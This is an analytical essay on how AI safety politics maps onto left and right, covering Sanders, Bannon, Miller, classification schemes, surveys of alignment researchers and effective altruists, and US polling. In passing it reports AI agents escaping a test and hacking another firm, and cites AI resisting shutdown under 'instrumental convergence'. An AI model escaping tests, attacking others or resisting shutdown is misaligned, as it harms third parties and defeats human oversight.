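The fear that AI could end humanity also developed among transhumanists, who want much more technology and hope to lift the limits of human life, including ageing and death. Many of these transhumanists distrusted government, but transhumanists have never agreed about politics, as Thomas recounts in *Up/Down Politics and Techno-Human Relations*. The socialist scientists J.B.S. Haldane and J.D. Bernal anticipated the movement in the early twentieth century, James Hughes helped develop a social democratic wing, and Max More inspired the libertarian "extropians".

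Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long described himself as broadly libertarian, is a fairly good example of a free-marketeer who wants AI development stopped. He joined the extropians' mailing list as a teenager in the 1990s, and in 2000 he co-founded the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, to build superintelligence as soon as possible. Within a few years he had concluded that a superintelligence with the wrong goals would kill everyone, and the institute turned to preventing that. Peter Thiel, a libertarian investor who later backed Trump, was one of its main early funders. In a March 2023 article in Time, Yudkowsky called for an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs and said that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by air strike.

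Nick Bostrom, another early transhumanist, showed how a longing for the far future can lead to an argument for delay. Thomas cites an estimate from Bostrom's 2003 paper that humanity loses 10²⁹ potential lives for every second it waits to settle the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own. Despite these losses, Bostrom argued against haste. Galaxies last for billions of years, so humanity would lose less than 1% of its possible future by waiting ten million years, but all of it by going extinct. Reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point is therefore worth a delay of more than ten million years.

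Thomas complains that this style of reasoning makes present-day wars and injustices "mere ripples" next to such numbers. The pause letter's critics, who studied present harms, had made a similar complaint. An accelerationist who accepts Bostrom's premises has to argue that the risk is tiny or that going faster lowers it.

### Sanders and the oligarchs

Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent and the best-known figure on the American left, came to AI through concern about jobs and wealth. In *Bernie Sanders, labor leaders warn of AI risks for workers*, Shapero quotes him as saying that AI and robotics have "some positive things" and asking how to make them improve life for more than Elon Musk and his fellow billionaires. Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a moratorium on new data centres. He also wants a one-time 50% tax on the stock of the top AI companies,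 paid into a public fund. In NPR's *Sen. Bernie Sanders wants to give Americans more control over AI*, he says the public would then hold half the seats on every major company's board, which he thinks would be enough to stop the owners from doing something harmful.

Bernie Sanders went further on 3 September 2026, when his Senate office's *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* announced a bill with Representative Greg Casar of Texas. The bill would ban superintelligence permanently and pause advanced AI until a new cabinet-level agency has written safety rules. The agency would monitor advanced systems, supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, and oversee the destruction of any superintelligence built despite the ban. Individuals who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years, which the announcement compares to the penalties for unlawfully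 developing nuclear weapons, and companies would face dissolution. The ban would also cover systems with dangerous abilities "like subverting shutdown commands", so it could cover models well short of superintelligence.

Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called Sanders the first prominent American politician to propose an outright ban. It judged that his position puts him with the "doomers" and does not fully match the traditional left–right spectrum. That seems right about the ban, which a libertarian like Yudkowsky could support, but the tax is about as far to the economic left as any proposal in American politics. The two proposals also conflict a little, because a public that owned half of the AI companies and received cheques from the fund would have a financial reason to let them grow. Sanders relies on the public's representatives to vote against their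 own dividends when safety requires it.

Other progressives share the same dislike of concentrated wealth but don't want a halt. Representative Ro Khanna presented seven ideas for "Democratic AI" when he appeared with Sanders at Stanford in February. According to Stanford, he wants technology to help people do their jobs better, and he wants workers to get a fair share of the profits when it makes a company more productive.

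### The conservative and religious case

Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist, warned about superintelligence at the National Conservatism Conference in Washington in September 2025. About 1,200 people had registered, including staff of the Trump administration. Miller began with an argument Yudkowsky had been making for two decades, that machines we cannot understand or control may exterminate us. Then, since many listeners find extinction too speculative, he asked what would happen if everything went well.

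Even then, he argued, superintelligence would ruin education, work, marriage and religion. AI tutors would teach children the values of the San Francisco Bay Area. Machines would take every job, so husbands would no longer be breadwinners and families would depend on welfare funded by the AI companies. Artificial partners would be too attractive for real ones to compete with. Developers without religious faith would build themselves a god. Miller also compared AI systems to immigrants who take jobs and never assimilate, and told conservatives that they were guarding the country's physical borders while leaving its digital ones open. He called for strict laws and treaties to stop all work on superintelligence worldwide, and for the people who do it to be treated as outcasts. He does not oppose AI as such, and advises a company that uses it to match people who want to marry and have children.

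Miller and Sanders agree about the risk of extinction, but if a superintelligence turned out to be safe, they would have the usual left–right disagreement over the welfare state. Sanders would tax the superintelligence and share out the proceeds, whereas Miller considers living on those proceeds one of the harms.

Steve Bannon, a White House strategist in Trump's first term who now hosts a podcast, has a larger following. Straight Arrow News' *Populists on the left and right see AI as a threat* reports that in May 2026 he joined more than 60 Trump allies in a letter from a conservative group, Humans First, asking the president to require testing and government approval of the most powerful models before release. In The Daily Signal's *Inside ‘the Most Brutal Fight in Washington’*, an interviewee named Estes describes an alliance of the pro-family, populist and national-security wings of Trump's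 coalition against the "tech accelerationist crowd", and says the three wings make up "80% plus" of the base. Estes is a partisan in the fight, so his figure is no substitute for a poll. Bannon told the same outlet that the accelerationists have "deep roots" in the White House and, on paper, by far the stronger coalition.

Some economic conservatives share the fear. Blaze Media's *When Bernie Sanders and I agree on AI* is by a policy writer who has opposed Sanders on health care and the Green New Deal for more than a decade, but found that Sanders's concerns about AI "mirrored my own". He sums this up as "different policies, same fears". This is weaker evidence than Bannon's letter, because someone who shares a fear may still reject every remedy proposed for it.

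### Sanders and Bannon in Washington

On 15 September 2026, Sanders and Bannon both spoke at the Pro-Human Assembly in Washington. The Future of Life Institute, which had published the pause letter three years earlier, organised the event. Reuters' *US Senator Sanders and podcaster Bannon, longtime foes, to urge AI restrictions* (2026) linked it to public alarm over Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon's resignation the week before.

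Sanders told an audience of several hundred, "When you are racing towards a cliff, you hit the brakes." *Hit the brakes* (Stan, 2026) reports that he accused Congress of having been "asleep at the wheel" under both parties, and asked Trump to negotiate a treaty with the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, that would pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. He said regulating AI was neither a progressive nor a conservative issue. Bannon spoke after him and attacked the same people. *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit* (Curi, 2026) quotes him as saying that Americans would no longer be "supplicants to the oligarchs".

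Sanders and Bannon disagreed about who should act. Sanders has a bill, and wants Congress to create an agency that outlasts any president. Bannon thinks Congress would take too long. "This is going to have to be executive action," he said. The two sides also differ over concentrated power. Straight Arrow News contrasts Bannon with Casar, Sanders's partner on the bill, who wants to break up concentrated power by legislating limits on it. Bannon wants to gather power in a president who will use it against the technology industry. A friendly president can issue an order quickly, but the next president can revoke it, and the current president has so far been reluctant to act. Bannon blames the technology companies for that reluctance, according to Reuters.

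They disagreed even more sharply about China. Sanders wants an agreement with Beijing. Bannon wants to "quarantine" the whole AI industry from the Chinese Communist Party, cutting China off from American chips and other technology, before turning to rules at home. Miller is closer to Sanders here. He argued in 2025 that the United States and China were racing off the same cliff, so neither would gain by cheating on a ban once both understood the danger. That conclusion holds only if both governments believe that any superintelligence would escape its makers' control. If either thinks it could keep control, it still has a reason to cheat, and Bannon's distrust of China looks more sensible.

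The day after the Assembly, the Democratic senator Elizabeth Warren also backed a pause on advanced AI. Curi found broad agreement that stronger safeguards were needed but much less on what they should be, and the Assembly did not produce a common programme.

### Left-wing critics who think AI is hype

Sanders is not typical of the intellectual left. Transformer's *The left is missing out on AI*, an essay published some months before the Assembly, argues that left-wing writers have mostly declined to take AI seriously. It quotes The Nation, The New Republic, The New York Review of Books and N+1, all describing language models as programs that rearrange or predict words without understanding them. The novelist and technology critic Cory Doctorow calls AI "just a word guessing program".

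The essay traces the view to the linguist Emily Bender, who co-wrote a 2021 paper that called such models "stochastic parrots". Bender holds that a system trained only on the form of language cannot "in principle" learn meaning. The essay replies that this is a claim about the definition of meaning. On Bender's terms, it would stay true however capable the models became, so it doesn't predict what they will be able to do. Readers who learned of the claim second-hand have mistaken it for a measurement of ability.

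The essay acknowledges three reasons why the view appeals to people. Technology investors had spent the previous decade promoting cryptocurrencies, which the left-wing writer Matt Bruenig calls useless for production. Chief executives sound insincere when they say their product might destroy the world but build it anyway. Researchers who expected fast progress tended to leave universities for companies with more computing power, so people who trust professors more than companies hear mainly from those who doubt it.

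Exposing AI and waiting for the bubble to burst makes sense if AI is a fraud, but N+1's autumn 2025 prediction that AI progress would stall failed badly. Three much stronger models came out within weeks. By the following September, according to Axios, OpenAI's president was suggesting that its newest model might qualify as AGI, and Sanders was citing an incident in which more than a thousand of the company's agents had escaped a test and hacked another firm. A market crash could still come.

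It is less clear how much of the left the essay describes, because it relies on quotations from magazines and social media that were chosen to make a point. It also concedes that left-of-centre politicians take AI more seriously than the intellectuals do. Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who ran for Congress on AI regulation, attributes this to politicians' daily contact with constituents worried about what AI can do. Still, the essay exposes a weakness in the mapping. Someone who thinks AI is fancy autocomplete may want strict rules on bias, surveillance or copyright, but has no reason to fear a catastrophe and so does not belong to the safety-focused camp. The essay finds that conservative magazines were more willing to treat the technology as real.

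### Other ways to draw the line

Several writers have proposed replacements for left and right. Virginia Postrel, then editor of the libertarian magazine Reason, put forward the most influential one in *The Future and Its Enemies* (1998). In her scheme, dynamists welcome an open-ended future that emerges from trial and error, with nobody in charge. Their opponents, who favour stasis, include reactionaries, who want to keep or restore a stable way of life, and technocrats, who accept change so long as experts direct it. Postrel had noticed nationalists on the right and environmentalists on the left fighting the same trade deals and inventions. The guest list of the Pro-Human Assembly fits the pattern she noticed.

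The futurist F.M. Esfandiary, who renamed himself FM-2030, had suggested a vertical axis 25 years before her. Thomas quotes his 1973 manifesto, in which he accepts "no human predicament as permanent". He considered both left and right "down" because they only try to improve life within the limits of the human condition. Steve Fuller and Veronika Lipinska later brought the axis closer to ordinary politics. Their "up" is transhumanist and favours taking risks with technology, while their "down" is precautionary and environmentally minded. Thomas openly sides with "down" and thinks "up" has become the outlook of technology billionaires allied with Trump.

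Populism is a third axis, which sets ordinary people against the AI companies and their owners. Straight Arrow News groups Casar and Bannon together on this basis and contrasts them with Senators Ted Cruz, a Republican, and Mark Warner, a Democrat, who are both writing AI bills without much talk of a technology elite. In *The Devil You Know*, Leicht uses a similar division to explain why David Sacks attacks the safety-focused camp more than any other adversary of the tech right, even though Leicht considers it perhaps the "least left-aligned, most pro-technology" of them.

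Leicht's explanation is that effective altruists are a safe target. They have no Republican senators on their side, whereas attacking people worried about jobs or children would start a fight with powerful Republicans. If so, part of the camp's left-wing reputation comes from its opponents needing an enemy outside their own coalition. This would be hard to prove, and Leicht presents it as one of several causes, along with old Silicon Valley quarrels and the camp's own hasty alliances.

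Gage lists six factions without placing them on an axis: Tech Right, AI Safety, AI Ethics, AI Populists, MAGA Populists and Pragmatists. In an earlier edition of her guide, *AI Factions*, she writes that the AI Populists use near-term harms such as surveillance and job loss to recruit people for larger demands about power and wealth. The Pragmatists, she writes, "shape bill text, not campaigns". Her guide also explains what different groups mean by the same slogans. For example, Andreessen's firm uses "Democratize AI" to mean deregulated open-source software, while the AI Populists use it to mean public ownership.

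### Eight people, five classifications

The table places eight people by what they have said or proposed. The labels are judgements from those positions, and some are debatable.

| Person | Position | Left or right | Postrel | Up or down | Populist? | Faction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| David Sacks | Fortune: any federal regulation will harm innovation | Right | Dynamist | Up | No | Tech Right |
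| Ted Cruz | Straight Arrow News: waivers from federal rules, no state AI laws | Right | Dynamist | Up | No | Tech Right ally |
| Dario Amodei | November 2026 essay: a law to control pace, but no general pause | Centre-left | Technocrat | Up | No | AI Safety |
| Bernie Sanders | Bernie Sanders's Senate office: ban superintelligence, pause advanced AI | Left | Technocrat | Mixed | Yes | AI Populist, AI Safety |
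| Ro Khanna | Stanford: AI that helps workers, who share the profits | Left | Technocrat | Mixed | Yes | AI Populist |
| Steve Bannon | Stan: executive action to slow AI | Right | Reactionary | Down | Yes | MAGA Populist |
| Geoffrey Miller | 2025 talk: stop work on superintelligence everywhere | Right | Reactionary | Down | Yes | MAGA Populist, AI Safety |
| Cory Doctorow | Transformer: AI only guesses the next word | Left | Unclear | Unclear | Yes | AI Ethics |

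Six of the eight have a clear view on whether government should slow the most advanced AI. Sacks and Cruz oppose it, while Amodei, Sanders, Bannon and Miller support it. Sacks's opposition is a little less absolute than Fortune's *Tech billionaires convince Trump to back off AI executive order* (2026) suggests, given his October concession about rules limited to true frontier companies. Eight hand-picked people are enough to find where a classification fails, but not to show how common any type is.

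The left–right axis classifies four of the six correctly but misclassifies Bannon and Miller. Bannon is hard to place even on a purely economic scale, because he is an economic nationalist who wants to limit the power of global corporations. The up–down axis misclassifies Amodei, who expects extraordinary benefits from AI but wants a law to slow it, and it would misclassify Yudkowsky and Bostrom for the same reason. It is of little use for placing Sanders, whose complaint is more about ownership than about human limits.

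Populism correctly places five of the six, and Amodei is again the exception. He asks for restraint but runs one of the companies that populists attack, so an axis that sets the people against the AI elite has no good place for him. It also puts Khanna beside Sanders, although Khanna's proposals, as Stanford reports them, are about how companies use AI and who profits. But it explains better than the other axes why Sanders and Bannon could share a platform, and why they agreed about oligarchs and little else. Populists know whom they want to restrain, but they still have to decide whether Congress or the president should do it, and what to do about China.

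Postrel's division sorts all six, which makes it the best of the five on this test. Part of its success is almost automatic, because a person who dislikes central control of technology will nearly always dislike a mandatory slowdown. The division also works poorly for anyone who wants the state to speed AI up. Williams and Srnicek would count as technocrats, as would an administration that hands out federal land for data centres, which puts them on the same side as people who want a pause. It also puts Amodei and Miller together under stasis, though Amodei wants AI to cure diseases and Miller thinks a superintelligence would ruin everything he values even if it worked perfectly.

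Gage's factions describe individuals more accurately than any axis, which is to be expected because there are six of them. But Sanders and Miller each have to be placed in two, and a person's faction does not determine how fast they think AI should be developed. Gage notes that the AI Safety faction is split between Yudkowsky's institute, which wants to shut everything down, and the part of the camp around Anthropic, which is building the technology.

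None of the five classifications fits Doctorow. Each sorts people by what they want from AI or by whom they trust with it, whereas he disagrees with the other seven about whether the technology is powerful enough for its pace to matter.

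## Surveys of safety researchers, effective altruists and technology founders

Yudkowsky, a libertarian, and Miller, a conservative, both want AI stopped, and surveys can help show how common such people are. The safety-focused camp is unusually easy to survey because many of its members gather on a few internet forums, where volunteers have collected statistics about them since 2009. There is much less evidence about accelerationists, and the nearest substitute is a study of technology founders from before the argument about AI became political.

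### Alignment researchers

The most direct evidence on the safety-focused camp comes from AE Studio, a software company that also works on AI alignment. In 2024 it surveyed about 125 alignment researchers, most of them under 30 and 84% male. Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop (2024) report in *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* that about 55% identified as progressive to some extent. Only four called themselves conservative. The others held a wide range of views, and many wrote in answers that were grouped as "Other". More than 60% of the researchers supported pausing or dramatically slowing AI development.

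The group leans left and wants AI slowed, which seems to support the mapping, but the safety researchers' moral values fit it less well. Berg and colleagues used a standard questionnaire that measures traditionalism (respect for authority and custom), compassion (fairness and care for the vulnerable) and liberty (personal freedom, resistance to government control and the right to personal wealth). The safety researchers scored low on traditionalism and high on compassion, as one might expect of progressives. Their liberty scores formed roughly a bell curve, leaning slightly towards more liberty, whereas most would be low if the field attracted people who like government control.

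AE Studio put the same questions to about 250 effective altruists who did not work on technical alignment. About 80% of them were progressive, and two were conservative. The alignment researchers scored significantly higher on liberty than the effective altruists did. Technical safety researchers therefore seem to be less left-wing and warier of the state than the effective altruism movement, from which many of them came.

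The safety researchers are not hostile to AI research either. Most disagreed that advancing AI's capabilities and doing alignment research were mutually exclusive, and most were willing to do safety research that might also make AI more capable. Berg and colleagues suspect that the researchers think AI is advancing so fast that their own work will hardly speed it up.

Temperament may explain some of the support for a slowdown. The researchers were more prone to negative emotions than the general population, and fewer than 15% were strongly inclined to take risks. But they were more outgoing, and many who led alignment organisations were extremely optimistic by nature, so the "doomer" stereotype only partly fits them.

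### Libertarians on LessWrong

AE Studio found nearly all of its respondents through LessWrong, which has long surveyed its own readers. In 2011, 34.5% of 1,090 respondents called themselves liberals, 32.3% libertarians and 2.8% conservatives. In *2022 Survey Results*, libertarians were the largest group at 33.9%, followed by liberals at 27.3% and social democrats at 16.4%. Liberals again outnumbered libertarians in 2023, by 32.3% to 25.2%, and in the 2024 survey, by 36.4% to 27.5%.

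The libertarians' brief lead probably means little. Only 186 people took the 2022 survey, and the gap between 56 libertarians and 45 liberals could easily be due to chance. The organiser had also mistakenly let people write in their own labels under "Other", and suspected that this drew responses away from the standard labels. Liberals led the next year, after the organiser moved the write-in answers to a separate question.

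A bigger problem is that the labels are ambiguous, and the questionnaire gave examples of what each one meant only in some years. "Liberal" suggests the Democratic Party to an American but often free markets to a European, and about half of the respondents in 2024 lived outside the United States. "Libertarian" is also ambiguous. After the 2011 survey, about 120 forum members chose from twelve more precise categories. The most popular, with 31%, combined left-libertarians with moderate liberals in the non-American sense. American-style liberals, progressives and social democrats made up 28%. Only 9% wanted a minimal state or none at all. Many people who tick "libertarian" on LessWrong may therefore accept a welfare state, and the label is weak evidence of whether they would accept a law on AI.

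The share of respondents who were conservative rose from 2% in 2023 to 5% in 2024, which fits some members' view that the forum has drifted to the right. But the number of conservatives rose from ten to thirteen, and the 2024 survey had half as many participants.

Not all LessWrong readers belong to the safety-focused camp. In 2024, 24% considered themselves members of the AI alignment community, 29% "sorta" did, and 47% did not. The most common way readers had discovered the site was through a work of Harry Potter fan fiction, so their politics partly reflects who enjoys that story and the long essays about reasoning that go with it.

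### Effective altruists and the centre-left

Effective altruists are further to the left. In the movement's 2022 survey of 3,567 people, 76.8% of those who answered the question about politics placed themselves on the left or centre-left, and 2.9% on the right or centre-right. By 2024 the left-leaning share had fallen to 70% and the right-leaning share had risen to 4.5%. Another 11.9% chose the centre and 7.3% called themselves libertarians.

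The table compares the recent surveys. For LessWrong, the left-leaning column combines liberals, social democrats and socialists. Percentages are rounded, and other answers are left out.

| Group and year | Took part | Left-leaning | Libertarian | Conservative or right-leaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LessWrong, 2022 | 186 | 50% | 34% | 2% |
| LessWrong, 2023 | 558 | 61% | 25% | 2% |
| LessWrong, 2024 | 279 | 57% | 28% | 5% |
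| Effective altruists, 2022 | 3,567 | 77% | 6% | 3% |
| Effective altruists, 2024 | 2,078 | 70% | 7% | 5% |
| Alignment researchers, 2024 | about 125 | 55% | not given | 3% |

Conservatives are rare in every row, but libertarians are common only on LessWrong. The safety-focused camp will therefore look left-wing to someone who knows it through effective altruism, but like an alliance of liberals and libertarians to someone who knows it through LessWrong. The questions differed, though. Effective altruists chose from a left-to-right scale with "libertarian" as a separate option, so a left-leaning libertarian had to choose between the two.

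The number of effective altruists who took the survey fell by about 40% between 2022 and 2024, and one reader suggested that left-wingers had quit over the movement's scandals. The organisers checked by following people who could be identified in both years. About as many left-wingers (77%) as centrists (74%) disappeared from the data. Of the 228 people who had called themselves left-wing in 2022 and gave their politics again in 2024, 61 had moved to the centre-left, so at least part of the shift came from people who stayed and changed how they described themselves.

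Among American effective altruists in 2022, the left outnumbered the right by about 37 to one. Youth does not explain this imbalance, since about 34% of all Americans aged 18 to 29 are liberal and 23% are conservative. Awareness may be a better explanation, because about twice as many Democrats as Republicans have heard of effective altruism, but it accounts for only a small part of the imbalance.

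The effective altruists in AE Studio's survey considered global health, animal welfare and research into which causes matter most to be the most promising areas. They had wrongly expected other effective altruists to put AI and other threats to humanity's survival first. The 77% left-leaning majority in 2022 therefore describes the pool from which much of the safety-focused camp was recruited, which includes many people who mainly want to prevent malaria or improve chickens' welfare.

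### Who fills in the forms

All of these surveys had self-selected respondents. AE Studio posted a link on LessWrong and promised to give $40 to a safety organisation for each eligible researcher who completed the form. It reported 93 donations, including 37 to AI Safety Camp, a training programme that had publicly said it needed money. The programme's supporters had a good reason to respond, even if they were new to the field.

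This could have inflated the support for a pause. In AE Studio's data, about 55% of the researchers who had published a paper on alignment supported a pause, compared with about 75% of those who had not, so the size of the majority depends heavily on who counts as an alignment researcher. AE Studio responds that about 80% of its respondents had funding for their work and about 75% had done it for more than a year. Some worked at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. This suggests that most respondents did work in the field, but it doesn't show how they differed from colleagues who ignored the link.

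Surveying only prominent people can leave out parts of the AI safety camp. *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* drew its respondents from an event about existential risks, meaning threats to humanity's survival. A commenter objected that people in other circles, such as those around Yudkowsky's institute and the campaign group Pause AI, also claim to care about these risks. Those circles contain some of the strongest supporters of a halt, so a survey that misses them could make the camp look more moderate than it is.

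Surveying the forums also misses most of the camp's newer conservatives. AE Studio ran its survey before Miller spoke at the National Conservatism Conference and before Bannon signed his letter to Trump. People who came to the issue through Bannon's podcast are unlikely to use LessWrong. If the safety-focused camp includes everyone who wants AI restrained for fear of catastrophe, these surveys describe its researchers and its oldest online communities, and probably undercount its right wing considerably.

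### Do left-wing researchers want a pause more?

Comparing people within one group is a better test of whether left-wing politics leads people to support AI safety than counting the left-wingers in the safety camp, because a count does not show why they joined. If politics does have this effect, left-leaning alignment researchers should be more likely than other alignment researchers to want AI slowed.

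AE Studio asked researchers about both their politics and a pause, so its data could show whether progressives were more likely to support one. It published the anonymous answers with a tool for analysing them, but Berg and colleagues do not report this comparison, and readers can't work it out from the totals. If exactly 55% of researchers were progressive and 60% wanted a slowdown, support among progressives could be anywhere from 27% to 100%.

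Berg and colleagues tried to predict the researchers' opinions from their personalities and moral values. They used a random forest, a program that builds many decision trees and combines their predictions. A tree might first divide people by their liberty score, then by their taste for risk, and continue until it can predict each person's answer. The program also ranks the scores by how much each one improved the predictions. For the question about pausing or dramatically slowing AI, the liberty score improved them most.

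The ranking shows that the liberty score was useful for predicting researchers' views on a pause, but not whether a high score went with support or opposition. The obvious interpretation is that researchers who valued liberty more were less keen on a pause. That would fit the weaker version of the argument from free markets, in which distrust of government makes people resist the remedies that the camp favours. The question also left open whether companies or a government would do the slowing, which could matter a great deal to a libertarian. Berg and colleagues suggest asking researchers about a government-enforced pause.

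A direct comparison of left and right would also need far more people. With only four conservatives, one person changing their answer would shift conservative support by 25 percentage points. Comparing progressives with everyone else is more practical, with groups of about 69 and 56 people, but their support would still have to differ by about 17 points for chance to be an unlikely explanation.

Readers of Astral Codex Ten, a blog by the psychiatrist Scott Alexander that is popular with LessWrong users, offer a much larger sample. *ACX Survey Results 2025* covers 5,975 people, and anyone can download the public data. In one of the blog's surveys, nearly 70% of readers placed themselves on the left half of the left–right scale. If the proportion was similar in 2025, well over a thousand respondents were on the right, enough to detect even a fairly small difference between left and right. Many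 readers belong to neither the accelerationist nor the safety camp, so their views on AI should vary more than those of alignment researchers.

The 2025 questionnaire covered both subjects. *The General Social Survey and the ACX Survey*, a post on LessWrong, compares the blog readers' answers about politics and AI with those of the American public, but does not check whether readers on the left worry more about AI than readers on the right. Such comparisons can mislead when the surveys ask different questions. The blog's readers at first appeared less worried about AI than the public because the national survey had asked about AI taking over jobs, while the blog had asked about existential risk.

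Field's survey of AI experts suggests that beliefs about the technology may matter more than politics. The experts fell into two broad groups, those who regard AI as a tool that people can control and those who regard it as an agent that people may be unable to control. Only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that an AI with almost any goal has reason to gain resources and avoid being switched off. The least worried experts tended to be the least familiar with such ideas, perhaps because learning the arguments makes people worry or because worried people seek them out. In either case, a socialist and a libertarian could both believe that an advanced AI would resist being switched off.

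### Founders who favour taxes and dislike regulators

Surveys of the safety-focused camp cover the political leanings of only one side of the AI debate. Accelerationists are harder to survey because effective accelerationism has no membership list for pollsters to sample from.

One alternative is to ask the public whether they share accelerationist beliefs. The Institute for Family Studies' *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* reports that 32% of American voters agreed with a statement by Andreessen that calls developing AI a moral obligation, and 31% disagreed. But someone who agrees with one statement in a poll may never have heard of the movement, and may still want strict rules on AI.

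Technology founders are a closer substitute for accelerationists, because they build and sell the products that accelerationists want sooner. In a study published in 2019, David Broockman, Gregory Ferenstein and Neil Malhotra surveyed hundreds of American technology entrepreneurs and compared their politics with those of campaign donors and ordinary voters from both parties.

The founders were mostly liberal. They supported higher taxes on the rich, universal health care, same-sex marriage and gun control, and they favoured free trade and more immigration. Most rejected the libertarian ideal of a state that provides only defence and police. They resembled committed Democrats on these issues but were much closer to Republicans on regulation. For example, they thought the government made it too hard to fire workers, and they wanted trade unions to have less influence.

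Support for redistribution combined with opposition to regulation does not fit on the economic left–right scale, which merges the two issues into one score. Suppose we score people from zero to ten on each issue, where ten is furthest left. A founder who scores nine on redistribution and one on regulation averages five, the same as a voter who scores five on both. Both would count as moderates, although the founder holds two strong opinions and the voter holds none. The average would also be a poor guide to the founder's view of an AI law, which would depend mainly on their attitude to regulation.

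Self-interest could explain why the founders wanted fewer rules, but not why they were willing to pay more tax. Broockman and colleagues argued that people who go into technology already hold distinctive values. They found some support for this at Stanford, where computer science undergraduates, most of whom had no company to protect, were more sceptical of regulation than biology undergraduates. If the researchers are right, opposing a Democratic regulation would not by itself turn founders into ordinary Republicans, because they would still want government to redistribute wealth while leaving business alone.

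The study is still limited evidence about accelerationists. Its questions about regulation mostly concerned workers and markets, and the founders answered them years before ChatGPT. Many of their companies had nothing to do with AI. A founder who opposes strict labour laws may also fear an AI catastrophe. Amodei, himself a founder, wants a law to control the pace of AI. The findings make it plausible that many people who want AI built quickly are otherwise liberal, but don't establish how many.

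Some of the best-known founders and investors have since changed parties. Andreessen supported Hillary Clinton in 2016. In July 2024 he and his business partner, Ben Horowitz, endorsed Trump, complaining about the Biden administration's policies on cryptocurrency and AI and its proposal to tax gains on unsold investments. Musk endorsed Trump the same month. The 2019 study would lead us to expect the complaints about cryptocurrency and AI, which concerned regulation, but not the one about tax, since most of the founders in the study wanted the rich to pay more.

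Those endorsements by a few rich men who publicly changed sides don't show how the typical founder votes. More than a hundred venture capitalists publicly backed Kamala Harris that summer, among them Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, and Vinod Khosla, an early investor in OpenAI. Altman kept the combination of beliefs that Broockman and colleagues had described. In July 2025 he wrote that he believed in "techno-capitalism", in which people should be encouraged to make a lot of money and society should find ways to spread the wealth widely. But he thought the Democrats had abandoned that idea, and called himself "politically homeless".

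## What the American public thinks about pace and regulation

Few Americans have founded a technology company or worked on alignment, so the general public is a separate test of whether views on AI follow the left–right divide. The weaker form of the free-market argument gives conservatives a reason to resist government remedies but hardly any reason to want faster AI. If ordinary voters think this way, Democrats and Republicans should mostly agree about pace and differ more about regulation.

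### Too fast, about right or too slow

In an Economist/YouGov (2026) poll of 1,604 adult citizens, conducted between 29 May and 1 June, 71% of Democrats, 66% of Republicans and 59% of independents said AI was advancing too quickly. The five-point gap between Democrats and Republicans could easily be due to chance. If each party supplied about a third of the sample, the margin of error on the gap would be about eight points.

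Independents gave a lower figure than either Democrats or Republicans. About a fifth of them chose neither "too quickly" nor "about the right pace". Only 1% of the whole sample said "too slowly", so most of that fifth must have been unsure.

Four months later, the gap looked very different. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reported on a poll of 2,140 adults by AP-NORC, a research centre run by the Associated Press and the survey organisation NORC. In that poll, 76% of Democrats but only 54% of Republicans said AI in the United States was developing too fast. AP-NORC (2026) gives margins of error of 4.3 points for Democrats and 4.7 for Republicans, which imply a margin of about 6.4 points for the difference between them, so the true gap in late September was probably between 16 and 28 points.

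The national totals in the two polls were almost identical, at 65% and 64%, but the Democratic figure was five points higher in September and the Republican figure 12 points lower. Chance is unlikely to explain a change that large. Different sampling methods may explain some of it, since AP-NORC recruits its panel by random sampling and YouGov relies on volunteers. AP-NORC's phrase "in the U.S." may also have reminded some Republicans of foreign competitors.

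Events may matter more. Ortutay and Sanders (2026) report in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that by late September leaders of AI companies were calling for a slowdown, and Trump had pushed back because he feared China would gain an advantage. Republicans who took their cue from the president had a new reason to call the pace about right. But the two polls were run by different organisations and surveyed different people, so they can't show that anyone changed their mind.

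Hardly anyone in either party wants AI to develop faster. In a YouGov poll, 66% of Republicans said AI was developing "too quickly" and 28% said "about the right pace", so at most 6% could have thought it was too slow. In AP-NORC's poll, 8% of all adults said "too slow". The parties differ mainly in how many of their supporters are content with the present pace. Some of those supporters may still count as accelerationists, because AI was developing extremely fast in 2026 and a person who wanted that to continue could answer "about right".

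### More regulation, or too little so far

Two-thirds of Americans want more regulation of AI and 12% want less, according to Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (October 2026). Support for more regulation was 74% among Democrats, 61% among Republicans and 56% among independents. Navigator is a progressive project that also advises on political messaging, so it has an interest in showing that regulation is popular. The 13-point gap between Democrats and Republicans is smaller than the gap in the best academic survey on the subject.

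For the first wave of *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center asked 1,330 adults in February and March whether the government had done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate AI. Among Democrats, 77% said "too little", as did 53% of Republicans. The center asked again in June and July, surveying 1,320 people, most of them from the first wave, and 80% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans said "too little".

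So far the polls fit the prediction fairly well. The partisan gap is five points on pace in YouGov's poll, 13 on regulation in Navigator's and 22 to 24 on regulation in Annenberg's. But AP-NORC found a 22-point gap on pace, and the gap on regulation can be small. In a Fox News poll of 1,002 registered voters in May, 83% of Democrats and 77% of Republicans said AI rules should put protecting the public interest ahead of promoting innovation (Balara, 2026, *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*). Age made a larger difference on that question, with voters over 64 favoring the public interest by 22 points more than voters under 30.

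Annenberg's gap is larger partly because it asked about what the government has already done, and answers to that question partly reflect opinions of Trump. In the summer wave, 31% of Republicans and 12% of Democrats thought the government had done about the right amount, while 9% and 8% thought it had done too much. If Republicans disliked AI regulation on principle, more of them should have chosen "too much". But the administration had been trying to remove rules, so Republicans who wanted few rules could also have chosen "about the right amount".

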